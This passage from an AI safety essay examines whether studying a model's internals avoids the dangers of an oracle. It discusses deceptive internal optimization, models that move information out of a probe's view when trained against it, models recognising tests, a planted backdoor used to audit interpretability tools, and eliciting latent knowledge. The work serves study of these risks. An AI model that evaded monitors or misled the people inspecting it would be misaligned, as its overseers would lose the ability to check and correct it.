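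Lukas Finnveden, also replying to Maxwell, found a more practical difference. Maxwell was imagining a model trained on a fixed set of situations and outcomes, while Finnveden was imagining developers who let the machine predict the future, wait to see what happens, and then train it on the result. The machine can then change the data that will be used to judge it, which makes the process more like reinforcement learning, even though the developers might think of it as ordinary prediction training. Finnveden was confident that an algorithm that tried random changes until its predictions came true would end up looking for fixed points.

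Vanessa Kosoy gave a small worked case in the same discussion. On each round the machine predicts A or B. If it predicts A, then A happens 99% of the time. If it predicts B, then B always happens. The machine assumes that its predictions have no effect, keeps an estimate of how often B occurs, and predicts B that often. If it predicts B on a fraction q of the rounds, B actually occurs on

q + 0.01 × (1 − q)

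of them. This is more than q unless q is already 1, so the estimate keeps rising until the machine predicts nothing but B. It had no goal of bringing B about and did not even represent its own influence, yet the world ends up all B.

A model without self-knowledge can also produce self-fulfilling prophecies in a way that looks more deliberate. Maxwell's follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, describes a machine that revises its forecasts until their parts agree with one another. If it forecasts that the Predict-O-Matic will announce X, but also that announcing X would lead to X′ instead, it changes the forecast to X′ and repeats the process until it reaches a fixed point. It can do this without identifying the Predict-O-Matic as itself.

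Kosoy's machine and Finnveden's both learn from a world that their own predictions have altered. A model frozen before anyone studies it does not learn this way. But if a laboratory publishes what it finds in one model and then trains the next model on newly published papers, it partly recreates the Predict-O-Matic's situation, with extracted findings in place of predictions.

### Searches inside the model

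Training on fixed data removes the reward for influencing the world, but it does not guarantee that the trained model is only a predictor. Hubinger's 2020 overview raises two doubts, one of which starts from the universal prior, an idealised method of prediction.

The universal prior gives every computer program that could have produced the data so far a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the program's length in bits, so shorter programs count for more. It predicts what comes next by a weighted vote among the programs that have been right up to now. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that this prior is "malign" because some short programs describe entire universes, and some of those universes might contain intelligent beings who want to influence whoever relies on the prior. Such beings could work out what data the user is probably looking at and arrange for their program to predict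 it correctly. Their program would gain weight with every correct prediction, until it gave a false one at a moment that mattered. Kosoy's comment describes the same danger for the Predict-O-Matic, since a hypothesis that is itself an agent can gain trust through correct predictions and later use it to mislead.

Hubinger concludes that microscope AI might contain deceptive optimization in the limit of perfect prediction. But no computer can calculate the universal prior, since it would have to run every program, and Hubinger notes that approximations a computer could run might be completely fine. A trained network does not combine the predictions of all possible programs, and it is hard to see how one of realistic size could contain a civilisation trying to influence its readers. A less exotic version of the argument avoids these objections. Training selects for accurate prediction regardless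 of why the predictions are accurate, so in principle it could favour an internal process that predicts well only as a means to another goal. That process would have a reason to influence what people find.

In Hubinger's two-step procedure, the check for optimization is supposed to catch such a process. The other doubt is whether the check makes sense. Take a model trained on the games of strong chess players. To predict the next move it may need to estimate which move is best, which means finding the action a that gives the highest expected value of the player's goal u in position x:

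a* = argmax E[u | a, x]

Unless the network has learned a shortcut, calculating this involves a search, which is optimization in Hubinger's sense. Hubinger thinks the same holds for any world model that can be used to answer "what is the best action for agent A in state x?" Developers would have to rule such questions out, make sure the model estimates the answers without optimizing, or find some other way to make answering them safe. Ruling them out would make the model worse, since a good model of people, companies or animals has to represent what they would do to get what they want.

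A model's internal search risks manipulating the reader when it runs over the model's own outputs or internal states and scores them by their effect on the reader. A search over the moves of a modelled chess player can be thorough without any bearing on the person studying the network. Current tools would have to distinguish these two kinds of search inside a network where the same machinery may serve both, which is much harder than detecting whether any search takes place. Hubinger also warns that a model might begin optimizing and become deceptive before the tools can detect it.

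Even a harmless search can produce advice in the everyday sense. If researchers read off that a company's best move in a given market is to cut its prices, they have found a recommendation, even though the model has no goal of getting anyone to follow it. Byrnes hopes for tools that go further and search the causes represented in a model for ways to bring about an outcome the user wants. The tool would do the searching and the user would supply the goal, which removes one motive for deceiving the user, but the plan can still have bad side effects that the user didn't think to exclude.

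### Training against the microscope

The discussion so far assumes that people only look at a model's internals, but interpretability researchers have also considered using what they see to train the model. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* lists feedback on process as one benefit of understanding networks, so that a model learns to make the right decisions for the right reasons, much as teachers ask students to show their work. Olah and coauthors warned that developers who do this are optimizing the model to look the way they want in their interface, and that if they aren't careful, "this may lead to the model fooling us".

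The mechanism needs no intention on the model's part. Suppose developers add a second term to the training objective:

total error = prediction error + μ × (how bad the model looks in the tool)

The constant μ sets how much the tool's readings count. Suppose the tool is a probe that detects whether the model uses a defendant's race to predict a court ruling. Training can reduce the second term by making the network stop using race, or by moving the information into a pattern that the probe doesn't read. The second solution leaves the prediction error as low as before, so it has the lower total error if race helps to predict the rulings in the data. The developers then see that the probe detects no use of race, and wrongly conclude that race plays no part in the courts' rulings.

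This undoes the separation that Byrnes asked for, since the reader's reaction has become part of the training objective. Choosing among finished models can have a similar but weaker effect. Olah calls it a "mulligan" when developers inspect a model, dislike what they find, discard it and train another. If they keep one model in ten, inspection has selected among ten possibilities, whereas gradient descent against the tool can apply the same pressure at each of many thousands of steps. But if developers keep retraining until nothing bad shows up, they may end up with a model whose problems the tool misses.

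Olah's team had a test of tools for this weakness, called the auditing game. One researcher secretly alters a network, perhaps so that it classifies any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another has to find the alteration using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. Success would show that the tools can find something a person put there, but it would be weaker evidence that they can find a problem that training had shaped to escape them.

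### Models that recognise a test

Byrnes's worry about self-knowledge has become less speculative since 2019. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of its model Claude Mythos 5.2, in which an investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript and a judge scored it. In 43% of transcripts, the readings linked an internal sense of being tested to a concrete choice the model made. So a model can represent that people may be examining it, and act on that. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea of how much these choices changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The audits are somewhat reassuring for microscope AI, because the tools did find the awareness inside the model.

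In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Neither this report nor Anthropic's audits reveal much about the representations that form in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model only learns to predict data. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind AISI's finding, tested frontier models before deployment, by which point developers have normally trained them much further. A model can also suspect that it is being tested without having arranged its internals for an inspector. A more direct experiment would give a model straight after pretraining the same scientific data with and without a note that researchers will study its internals, and check whether the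 features those researchers rely on change.

### When the argument holds

Byrnes's argument supports a real difference between a microscope and a manipulative adviser if the model meets four conditions:

- Its developers chose the training data in advance, and neither the model's outputs nor earlier findings from it affected them.
- Nobody used the interpretability tools, or readers' reactions to what the tools displayed, to adjust the weights or to choose among many trained models.
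- Any search inside the model concerns the things it predicts, and none of it scores the model's own outputs or internal states by their effect on readers.
- The weights stay frozen while people study the model, and the inputs they give it don't make the study itself part of what it has to predict.

Developers can guarantee most of these conditions by keeping records of how they trained and used the model. But only an inspection of the model could confirm the condition on searches, and the tools for that inspection are the ones a deceptive model would have to fool. The other conditions make such a model less likely by removing the rewards that would produce one, but they don't rule it out.

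An oracle that met the same conditions would be equally protected from manipulation. Findings from inside a chatbot trained on raters' reactions lack this protection. Once people act on what they get from a system, it can push the world in one direction without modelling any consequences, as Kosoy's machine illustrates.

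## Theory: what follows once people act on a finding

Even a model that cannot try to influence its readers affects the world once they act on what they find in it. Writers on AI safety debated a similar arrangement in 2011 and 2012, with Google Maps as their main example.

### The debate over tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, complained in 2012 that the Singularity Institute, a group working on AI safety, had neglected the difference between tools and agents. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the argument. Both tools and agents calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed body of data. An agent then takes that action, while a tool shows it to the user along with its likely results and some alternatives. Google Maps, for example, scores routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one, and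 a driver who dislikes it can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect such a program to trick the driver, because it isn't instructed to get the driver to do anything.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) focuses on the step where a program shows its results to a person. The chess computer Deep Blue can recommend a pawn move, but the full reason for the move is a tree of billions of possible continuations. A program that explained the move would need a standard for choosing what to show, and Yudkowsky doubted that a safe one would be easy to write. In an example he took from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program reports that death is certain and close, and the patient commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

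Stuart Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* (2012) likewise calls the ability to summarise plans almost the entire problem. Armstrong adds that a tool that ranks plans by their results would favour plans that people cannot stop halfway. A plan that began by killing people one at a time would score badly, because people would call it off after one or two deaths. A plan whose purpose became clear only when it was too late to stop it could score well. Plans that kept bringing people back to the tool could also score well, since most plans go better with a superintelligent helper.

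A model that people only study doesn't rank plans or write explanations, so these arguments apply instead to whatever does. Someone has to decide which of a sparse autoencoder's millions of features to display, and another model may write the labels. If developers tuned the display so that its users made good decisions, they would recreate the problem that Yudkowsky and Armstrong described. A display that lists features by a fixed rule, such as how often each one is active, avoids that problem.

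Two other worries about a model's advice apply equally to knowledge extracted from its internals. The first is that people may be unable to evaluate it. Yudkowsky imagined an oracle recommending a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, when no human could work out whether the protein would fold as promised. A feature inside a model can be just as hard to assess by thought alone. The second worry is misuse. In an earlier exchange with the programmer Jaan Tallinn (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), Karnofsky agreed that a Google Maps for any goal would be "an enormously dangerous entity" because it would help its users get whatever they wanted. If people learned how to build a weapon by studying a model's internals, the weapon would be as harmful as if the model had told them how to build it.

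### Influence without advice

The claim that a model becomes an input to its readers' decisions can be stated as a test. Let d(f) be what a person would decide after learning finding f, with everything else they know held fixed. The finding influences the decision if some other finding f′ would have led to a different one:

d(f) ≠ d(f′)

Any useful microscope passes this test, and so does a road map. If the map had shown the bridge a mile further north, the driver would have turned off later. A textbook also passes when a doctor copies a dose from it. Its author may well have meant to advise doctors, but the doctor would depend on the printed number in the same way if it were a misprint. So, as with the nurse's thermometer, influencing a decision is not enough to make something advice.

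The harm from a false finding depends on what else could change the decision. Suppose a map shows a bridge that a flood has carried away. A driver who is watching the road will stop at the bank, but a driver in thick fog may not. If the decision is d(f, e), where f is the finding and e is the person's other evidence, a false finding does most harm when the decision varies with f but hardly at all with e. An independent check adds to e, which limits the damage from errors in the model.

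### When publishing a finding changes the facts

Some facts change in response to what people publish about them. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is about. In their example, a bank estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default, so it charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

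Ordinary machine learning looks for parameters θ that give a low average error on data from a fixed distribution 𝒟. Perdomo and colleagues let the distribution depend on the model, and define the performative risk as

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from 𝒟(θ)

Here ℓ is the penalty for the model's error on an example Z, and E is the average over examples. The parameters appear twice because they determine both the predictions and the distribution of examples used to score them. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) makes the distribution depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters. With a microscope, the distribution would depend on the finding that people extract and publish.

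Imagine that researchers study a model trained on restaurant receipts and publish an estimate, t, of the average tip as a percentage of the bill. Without any published figure the average is 10%. Some diners copy what they believe is normal, so publishing t moves the true average to

10 + 0.5t

The first model's estimate is 10, and publishing it raises the average to 15. A second model, trained on the new receipts, gives 15, and publishing that raises the average to 17.5. The next two estimates are 17.5 and 18.75. Each round halves the remaining distance to 20, the solution of t = 10 + 0.5t.

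Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable, because retraining a model on the world it has produced gives back the same model. They prove that retraining converges on a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

where ε limits how far the data can shift for a given change in the model, γ is the least curvature of the penalty, and β limits how fast the slope of the penalty can change. For squared error in the tipping example, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1, and ε is 0.5. If every published percentage point raised the average by 1.5 points, the estimates would go 10, 25, 47.5 and keep climbing. Retraining can also go back and forth forever. In another of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower, so the predictions alternate between 1 and 0. A traffic forecast that sent every driver to the same empty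 road could behave rather like this.

Stability doesn't show that the result is good. At 20%, the model predicts the average tip exactly, but diners are tipping twice as much as they did before anyone studied the receipts. Stability doesn't even guarantee a low performative risk. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which methods that look for stable points settle on the one with the highest performative risk.

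Developers could try to minimise the performative risk directly, but that brings back a danger from the discussion of manipulation. Perdomo and colleagues describe a coin whose chance of landing heads depends partly on the forecast. With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2 in their notation, the stable forecast is 62.5% heads, which matches how often the coin then lands heads. The forecast with the lowest performative risk is about 66.7%, even though the coin would then land heads only about 63.3% of the time. This exaggerated forecast has a lower risk because it makes the coin slightly more predictable. Ordinary retraining never produces this exaggeration, because each round treats the data as given.

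Reading a frozen model once does not start this process. The tipping model gives 10 however often people study it. Publishing that figure moves the average to 15, which makes the finding out of date, but the model is not retrained on the new receipts, so the average stops there. The gap between the effects of publishing once and retraining repeatedly grows as people respond more strongly. If the true average were 10 + 0.9t, one publication would raise it from 10 to 19, while repeated retraining would push it towards 100.

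A frozen oracle would have the same protection. For many findings the question doesn't arise. Proteins, for example, fold the same way whatever anyone publishes about them. But publishing a finding about people can change how they behave. If researchers published how defendants' faces affect judges' rulings, some judges might rule differently, and a later model would learn from the changed rulings.

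### Experiments on over-reliance

Other evidence protects people only if they use it. Researchers have mostly tested whether people do so when given AI answers and explanations. The same habits probably matter for findings about the world extracted from a model's internals. *Show me the evidence* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, or inappropriately leaving a decision to the system.

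In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), Mishra, Holstein and colleagues asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. Each person judged 16 listings with advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which was correct for exactly 75% of them. Everyone saw the model's overall verdict, and half also saw its separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and the specifications alone. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered factual questions with help from a chatbot that gave answers alone, with explanations, with links to sources, or with both. The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

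| Study | What people saw | Agreed with correct AI | Agreed with wrong AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues | Overall verdict | 69.8% | 58.1% |
| Mishra and colleagues | Overall and separate verdicts | 74.7% | 64.2% |
| *Fostering Appropriate Reliance* | Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| *Fostering Appropriate Reliance* | Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| *Fostering Appropriate Reliance* | Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |

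The separate verdicts made people more willing to follow the model whether or not it was right, but only when the two verdicts agreed. The researchers had chosen the listings so that agreement between the verdicts did not indicate accuracy. Explanations from the chatbot also made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, even though people given sources without an explanation clicked on them for only about 28% of questions.

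*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which seeing a model's intermediate steps helped people resist its errors. A concept bottleneck model first detects a few named concepts in its input and then computes its answer from those concepts alone. In the experiment, 363 people sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent ones. On emails the model got wrong, people who saw only its answer were right 55% of the time, while people who also saw its concepts, such as "time pressure", were right 68% of the time. Across all the emails, the two groups' accuracy was closer, at 81% and 83%.

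In the other experiment, 342 people tried to tell two species of sparrow apart, and some could correct the model's concepts and see its answer change. About a third of that group never made a correction. Those who made at least one were right 86% of the time, compared with 79% for people who saw only the model's answer, though more motivated people may have been more likely to make corrections.

These results fit together if what matters is whether people can check the model's claims against something outside the model. People can look at a photograph to see whether a sparrow has a striped chest, and they can compare a chatbot's claims with a source. A verdict of "overpriced, judging by the photographs" gives them little to check. If that is right, an extracted finding will help people catch a model's mistakes when they can examine the parts of the finding, and will otherwise mainly make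 the model more persuasive. Findings that rely on concepts people don't have would be the hardest to examine.

Even experts may agree with a model more often than it is right. In an experiment from *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts who did not correct the model's concepts agreed with it 81% of the time, although it was right only about 70% of the time. Experts who did correct concepts agreed with its initial answers 66% of the time.

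*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) reports the experiment closest to a microscope. Eighty people wrote instructions for an emotional support chatbot, and some saw readings from inside the model that predicted how empathetic, flattering or toxic it would be. To get a reading, the researchers took the model's average internal numbers when it showed a trait, subtracted the average when it showed the opposite, and measured how far the new instructions pushed the model in that direction. The readings increased people's trust in the chatbot but did not change how often they revised their instructions. Some of that trust may have been misplaced, because in the researchers' own tests, the amount of hallucination they had asked for explained only 34% of the variation in the hallucination reading.

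People's reported trust is also a poor guide to what they do. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that matched evidence to each claim in a chatbot's answers about research papers. The 26 participants reported less trust in the language model, but the study found no significant change in how much they relied on it. A study that small could easily miss a moderate change.

Most of these experiments asked people for quick judgments with little at stake. Scientists may spend months on one finding, so they will probably catch more errors than the participants did. But if they can compare the finding only with further readings from the same model, extra time may just make them more confident.

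### Findings that go straight into decisions

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* proposes that insights from a microscope could also inform actions "in some automated way", without anyone deliberating.

Tallinn had raised this possibility with Karnofsky in 2011. A predictor might have no goals, but someone could connect it to a trivial "master" program, such as one that repeatedly asks the predictor which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then sends that data. Karnofsky replied that Google Maps doesn't drive a car unless someone connects the two, and that connecting them was neither easy nor tempting. That reply was already weak in 2012, when Yudkowsky pointed out that AI programmers were generally more interested in self-driving cars than in route planners. Tallinn also expected competing groups to cut the time their systems spent waiting for people.

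The conditions that protect readers from manipulation apply only to the model by itself. A frozen predictor can meet all of them, but if a master program uses its predictions to choose actions by their results, the combined system does consequence modelling. A microscope is harder to connect to such a program than an oracle is, because someone has to work out what a feature means before the program can use it. This obstacle will shrink as models get better at interpreting features.

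Bringing a person back into a decision does not necessarily make it more accurate. In the experiment by Mishra and colleagues, following GPT-5.1's advice on every used car would have been right 75% of the time, but the four groups were right only 62% to 67% of the time. They overruled correct advice more than twice as often as wrong advice. The better reason to involve a person is to stop rare but very harmful mistakes, as Armstrong's planners would after the first death or two.

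A person about to publish the latest tipping figure might also notice that tips have risen since the previous report and wonder whether the report caused the increase. An automated process that extracts the figure, publishes it, gathers new receipts and retrains the model would continue regardless. The model's estimate would be within 0.2 points of 20 after six retrainings, which would take six years if it retrains annually and less than a week if it retrains daily. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of performative prediction, describes methods that slow the changes between rounds of retraining, which would also give people more time to notice the feedback.

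Applying a finding automatically can be sensible. A thermostat switches on a boiler without anyone's approval, and this is safe enough because people have tested thermostats and a faulty one can do only limited harm. Similarly, a bank that found a link between some habit and unpaid loans could test the link on past loans, then apply it automatically as a fixed rule. The bank would take a much greater risk if it let software extract new links from each retrained model and use them to set interest rates. Nobody would have examined a link before it affected what customers paid, and the high rates could cause some of the defaults that the next model learned from.

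## Experiments on whether a model's concepts match the world

A bank that finds a link in a model between a habit and unpaid loans can describe the link only if the model's concept resembles one that people already have. If a model can predict well with very different concepts, people who study its internals may misread those concepts, or may learn something true that keeps them from looking for a better explanation. Researchers have tested for this mismatch using planetary orbits, where physicists already know which concepts to expect.

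### A model that predicts orbits but not forces

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained those ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems. The force between two bodies depends on their masses and the distance between them:

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's mechanics. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions of these bodies every week or every six months. They sorted each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins, so that the network could treat positions rather like words. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next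 position. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. When it predicted a hundred steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet hadn't moved.

To find out what the model had learned beyond this task, the researchers used what they call an inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to draw some conclusions rather than others from limited data. Unlike an ordinary probe, this test does not examine a model's representations. It has four steps:

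1. Choose a theory of the world that assigns a state to every input. In Newtonian mechanics, the state of an orbit consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Create many small datasets in which the output depends only on the state.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each dataset, which means training it a little further.
4. Compare the outputs that these copies give for new inputs.

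A model that organises its inputs by state should treat two inputs with the same state alike, whichever dataset it has just learned from. It should also often treat inputs with different states differently. For yes-or-no outputs, Vafa and colleagues measure these tendencies as

respecting state = P(same output | same state)
distinguishing state = 1 − P(same output | different states)

Both measures matter, because a model that always answers "yes" respects state perfectly but distinguishes nothing.

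Orbits vary continuously, so the researchers instead compared the transformer with a reference model that received the true states. They fine-tuned the transformer on 100 datasets of 100 examples each. It often gave similar outputs for orbits with very different states, and different outputs for orbits with very similar ones.

They also fine-tuned it to predict force directly. For the planets of our own solar system, they supplied 1% of the true forces, and the model predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test with 10,000 simulated solar systems, they applied symbolic regression to the model's predictions. This is a program that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers, in this case from the two masses and the distance. It found a different formula for each of five samples, including

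F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁))

In this formula, the strength of gravity does not depend on distance. When the researchers gave the program the reference model's predictions instead, it recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

The network probably does not contain these odd formulas. Symbolic regression always returns a formula, and the formula will be nonsense if no short one fits. The results are better evidence that the model had no single rule for force than that it had learned a strange one. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it had learned separate rules of thumb for separate tasks.

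Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest why. To predict moves, a network has to distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, but different boards can allow the same moves. When the researchers fine-tuned models to reconstruct the board, the models often got the board wrong but the set of legal moves right. They had learned roughly as much about the board as their task required. Even so, a transformer learned a lot about the board by predicting moves. It could then learn to tell which player had more tiles with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one that started from scratch.

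Someone hoping to extract physics from a predictive model therefore can't assume that it needs a physicist's concepts to predict accurately. But the inductive bias probe tests how a model behaves after further training, so it doesn't show whether the original network encoded force in some form.

### How Newton's concepts appeared

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, searched the network released by Vafa and colleagues for an internal direction that matched the planets' true coordinates. The best one accounted for only about 86% of the variation, and points on a circular orbit appeared as four blurry clouds. Each bin had started training with a random list of numbers, so neighbouring bins were initially no more alike than distant ones, and the network only partly learned which bins were close together. A network that represents positions this poorly would struggle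 to calculate the distance in Newton's law.

Liu and colleagues then trained models on a simpler problem, with one planet orbiting a fixed sun, and made three changes. First, they gave the models coordinates as ordinary numbers, which removed the need to learn a map. This let small errors build up until some predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away, so they added random noise to the past positions during training to make the models more robust. Finally, they varied how many past positions a model could use.

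The number of past positions matters because Newton's mechanics needs only two. If r is the planet's position relative to the sun and m is its mass, then over a short time Δt

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + (Δt)² · F/m

The last two positions show the planet's speed and direction, and the force changes that motion. A model with a hundred past positions can also fit an ellipse to them and continue along the curve. Liu and colleagues used linear probes to check which approach each model took. The table gives the share of variation that the probes could account for, where 1 is a perfect match.

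| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Models trained on the same orbits thus represented them mainly in Newton's terms or mainly in Kepler's, depending on how many past positions their designers gave them. Liu and colleagues chose to test two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's equations. Researchers studying an unfamiliar subject would have no such hint and would probably keep whichever model predicted best. In this experiment, the model with more past positions was more accurate, since fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise.

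These experiments support the complaint about framing better than the complaint about error. Planets do move in ellipses, so someone who learned this from the longer-memory model would have learned a fact, but would have had little reason to think about force. They could still come to it later, as Newton did by building on Kepler's work. The findings also depended on the researchers' choices as well as on the model, since Liu and colleagues found force because they trained a probe for it.

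A concept that people can read from a model may also contribute little to its predictions. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, trained planetary models to predict positions and to report quantities such as force and angular momentum. Learning to report angular momentum improved the models' position forecasts, but more accurate reports of physical quantities did not necessarily make long-range forecasts more reliable. The researchers also had to calculate the correct quantities themselves for this training, which is possible only when people already know the physics.

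### Translating between two ontologies

Force is an easy case because people have a word for it and can calculate it. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the AI safety organisation Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider models that represent the truth using concepts people lack. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

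In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. It considers many complicated plans, predicts what a camera will show after each one, and carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video accurately, the system must somehow represent the tampering, even though the video won't show it.

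Its developers could add a "reporter", a second part of the network that uses the predictor's internals to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They could train the reporter on simple cases in which people can tell what happened. Two kinds of reporter would answer these cases correctly. A direct translator finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. Their answers differ only when the video would fool people, which is when the developers need the truth. If people mislabel any of the training cases, the human simulator fits the labels better.

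Reading the internals does not remove this difficulty. A probe for "the diamond is in the room" is a very small reporter. If researchers train it on videos they can judge, training may find a direction that tracks the diamond or one that tracks what the camera shows, since both would classify every labelled video correctly. The researchers could test the probe on cases where someone had secretly moved the diamond and knew where it was, but this works only for tricks a person can think of. Christiano and colleagues also suggest comparing answers across similar situations. If a reporter mentions tampering when the signs are visible but not in an almost identical case where they are hidden, it is probably simulating a person.

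Some mismatches make the translation harder than others. A predictor might represent what occupies each point in space without representing the diamond separately. A simple program could then check every point until it found the diamond. Christiano and colleagues also imagine a model that forecasts society from principles about how ideas spread, without referring to any individual's beliefs. They worry most about a messy mismatch, in which the model's computations have no short explanation in terms people would recognise.

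One proposed solution is to favour simple reporters, because the sort of dictionary a translator needs should be simpler than the model of human reasoning a simulator needs. But if the predictor is much larger than a person's model of the world, the dictionary could be longer than the model of human reasoning. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can imagine any plausible case in which it fails. They therefore show only that nobody has a guarantee of correct translation, which is a much weaker claim than that translation usually fails.

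They also give a reason for hope that applies to microscope AI. Suppose aliens were simulating our universe and gave us the code. We might have needed thousands of years to discover the rules by ordinary science, but we could learn them far more quickly by studying the code as it ran. Once we found how its parts correspond to familiar objects, the match might be obvious. That seems plausible for a model whose concepts combine neatly into ours, but less so for one whose computations are messy.

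### New words for a model's concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, think people should stop trying to fit every machine concept into an existing word. They assume that humans and machines divide the world into concepts differently, and they propose new words (neologisms) for the concepts that each lacks.

One reason is confirmation bias. In 2017 OpenAI called a unit in a network a "sentiment neuron" because its activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept something like "sentiment-M", with the M standing for machine, to remind researchers that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways they haven't yet discovered. They also argue that a short name lets people combine a concept with others, as "house" does in "houseboat". A useful word has to be general enough to come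 up often and specific enough to be informative.

They demonstrated the idea with Gemma, a small language model from Google. They added a new word, "good-M", to its vocabulary and trained only the list of numbers that represents the word. To capture Gemma's own concept of a good response, they had it write several answers to each of many requests and score them. They then adjusted the numbers until asking for a "good-M" response made the highest-scoring answers more likely and the lowest-scoring ones less likely.

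When asked for an "extremely good-M" tiramisu recipe, Gemma wrote an effusive one. When asked for an "extremely not good-M" recipe, it refused, saying that it couldn't provide unsafe recipes. The refusal was informative because refusals were often among the answers that Gemma scored lowest. The effect on scores was modest: "extremely good-M" responses scored 3.8 out of 5, and "extremely not good-M" responses scored 3.2.

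The new word gave the researchers a way to refer to Gemma's concept, but they still had to work out its meaning from examples. This was better than labelling the concept "good", which would have hidden how it differs from the ordinary meaning of that word. A new word doesn't show whether a concept corresponds to anything in the world, and "good-M" referred only to Gemma's own scores. People can learn a machine's concepts in at least some cases, as with AlphaZero's chess concepts. New words reduce misreading, but the more people adopt a model's vocabulary, the more the model may influence which questions they ask, which is the concern behind the framing objection.

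### Whether good models converge on the same concepts

The framing objection would be much weaker if any sufficiently good model ended up with much the same concepts. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI safety researcher John Wentworth has developed, predicts something like this. According to the hypothesis, most details of a physical system make no difference to anything far away, so many kinds of learner will discover the same short summaries of what does matter. For example, a gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but its temperature and pressure are enough to predict most of its effects on its surroundings. If the hypothesis is right, the concepts researchers find inside a model should usually be ones that people have or could learn.

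The platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, makes a related prediction. As networks become more capable, it says, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from text and others from images. Huh and colleagues tested this with 1,024 pictures and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that an image model represented most similarly. They did the same for the captions with a language model, then measured the overlap:

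agreement = average of (number of shared neighbours) / k, with k = 10

More capable language models had representations more similar to those of image models. Scores also rose on a second measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the whole pattern of similarities instead of only the nearest neighbours.

Some of that rise may be an artefact. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that networks with more numbers per layer can look more alike by chance. Networks with more layers also provide more pairs of layers to choose the best match from. To correct for this, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the pairing between pictures and captions to measure the scores produced by chance. After the correction, the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA score fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared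 neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which things are similar, but not on how things are arranged overall.

Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse, since in a collection of 1,024 pictures the nearest neighbour of a car may just be another vehicle. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million in *Back into Plato's Cave*, the agreement for ten neighbours fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. In their illustration, an image model now finds a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Both matches are reasonable, but they reflect different ways of grouping things. Agreement stayed high between models of the same kind of data, so it may depend more on sharing a type of data than on representing the same world.

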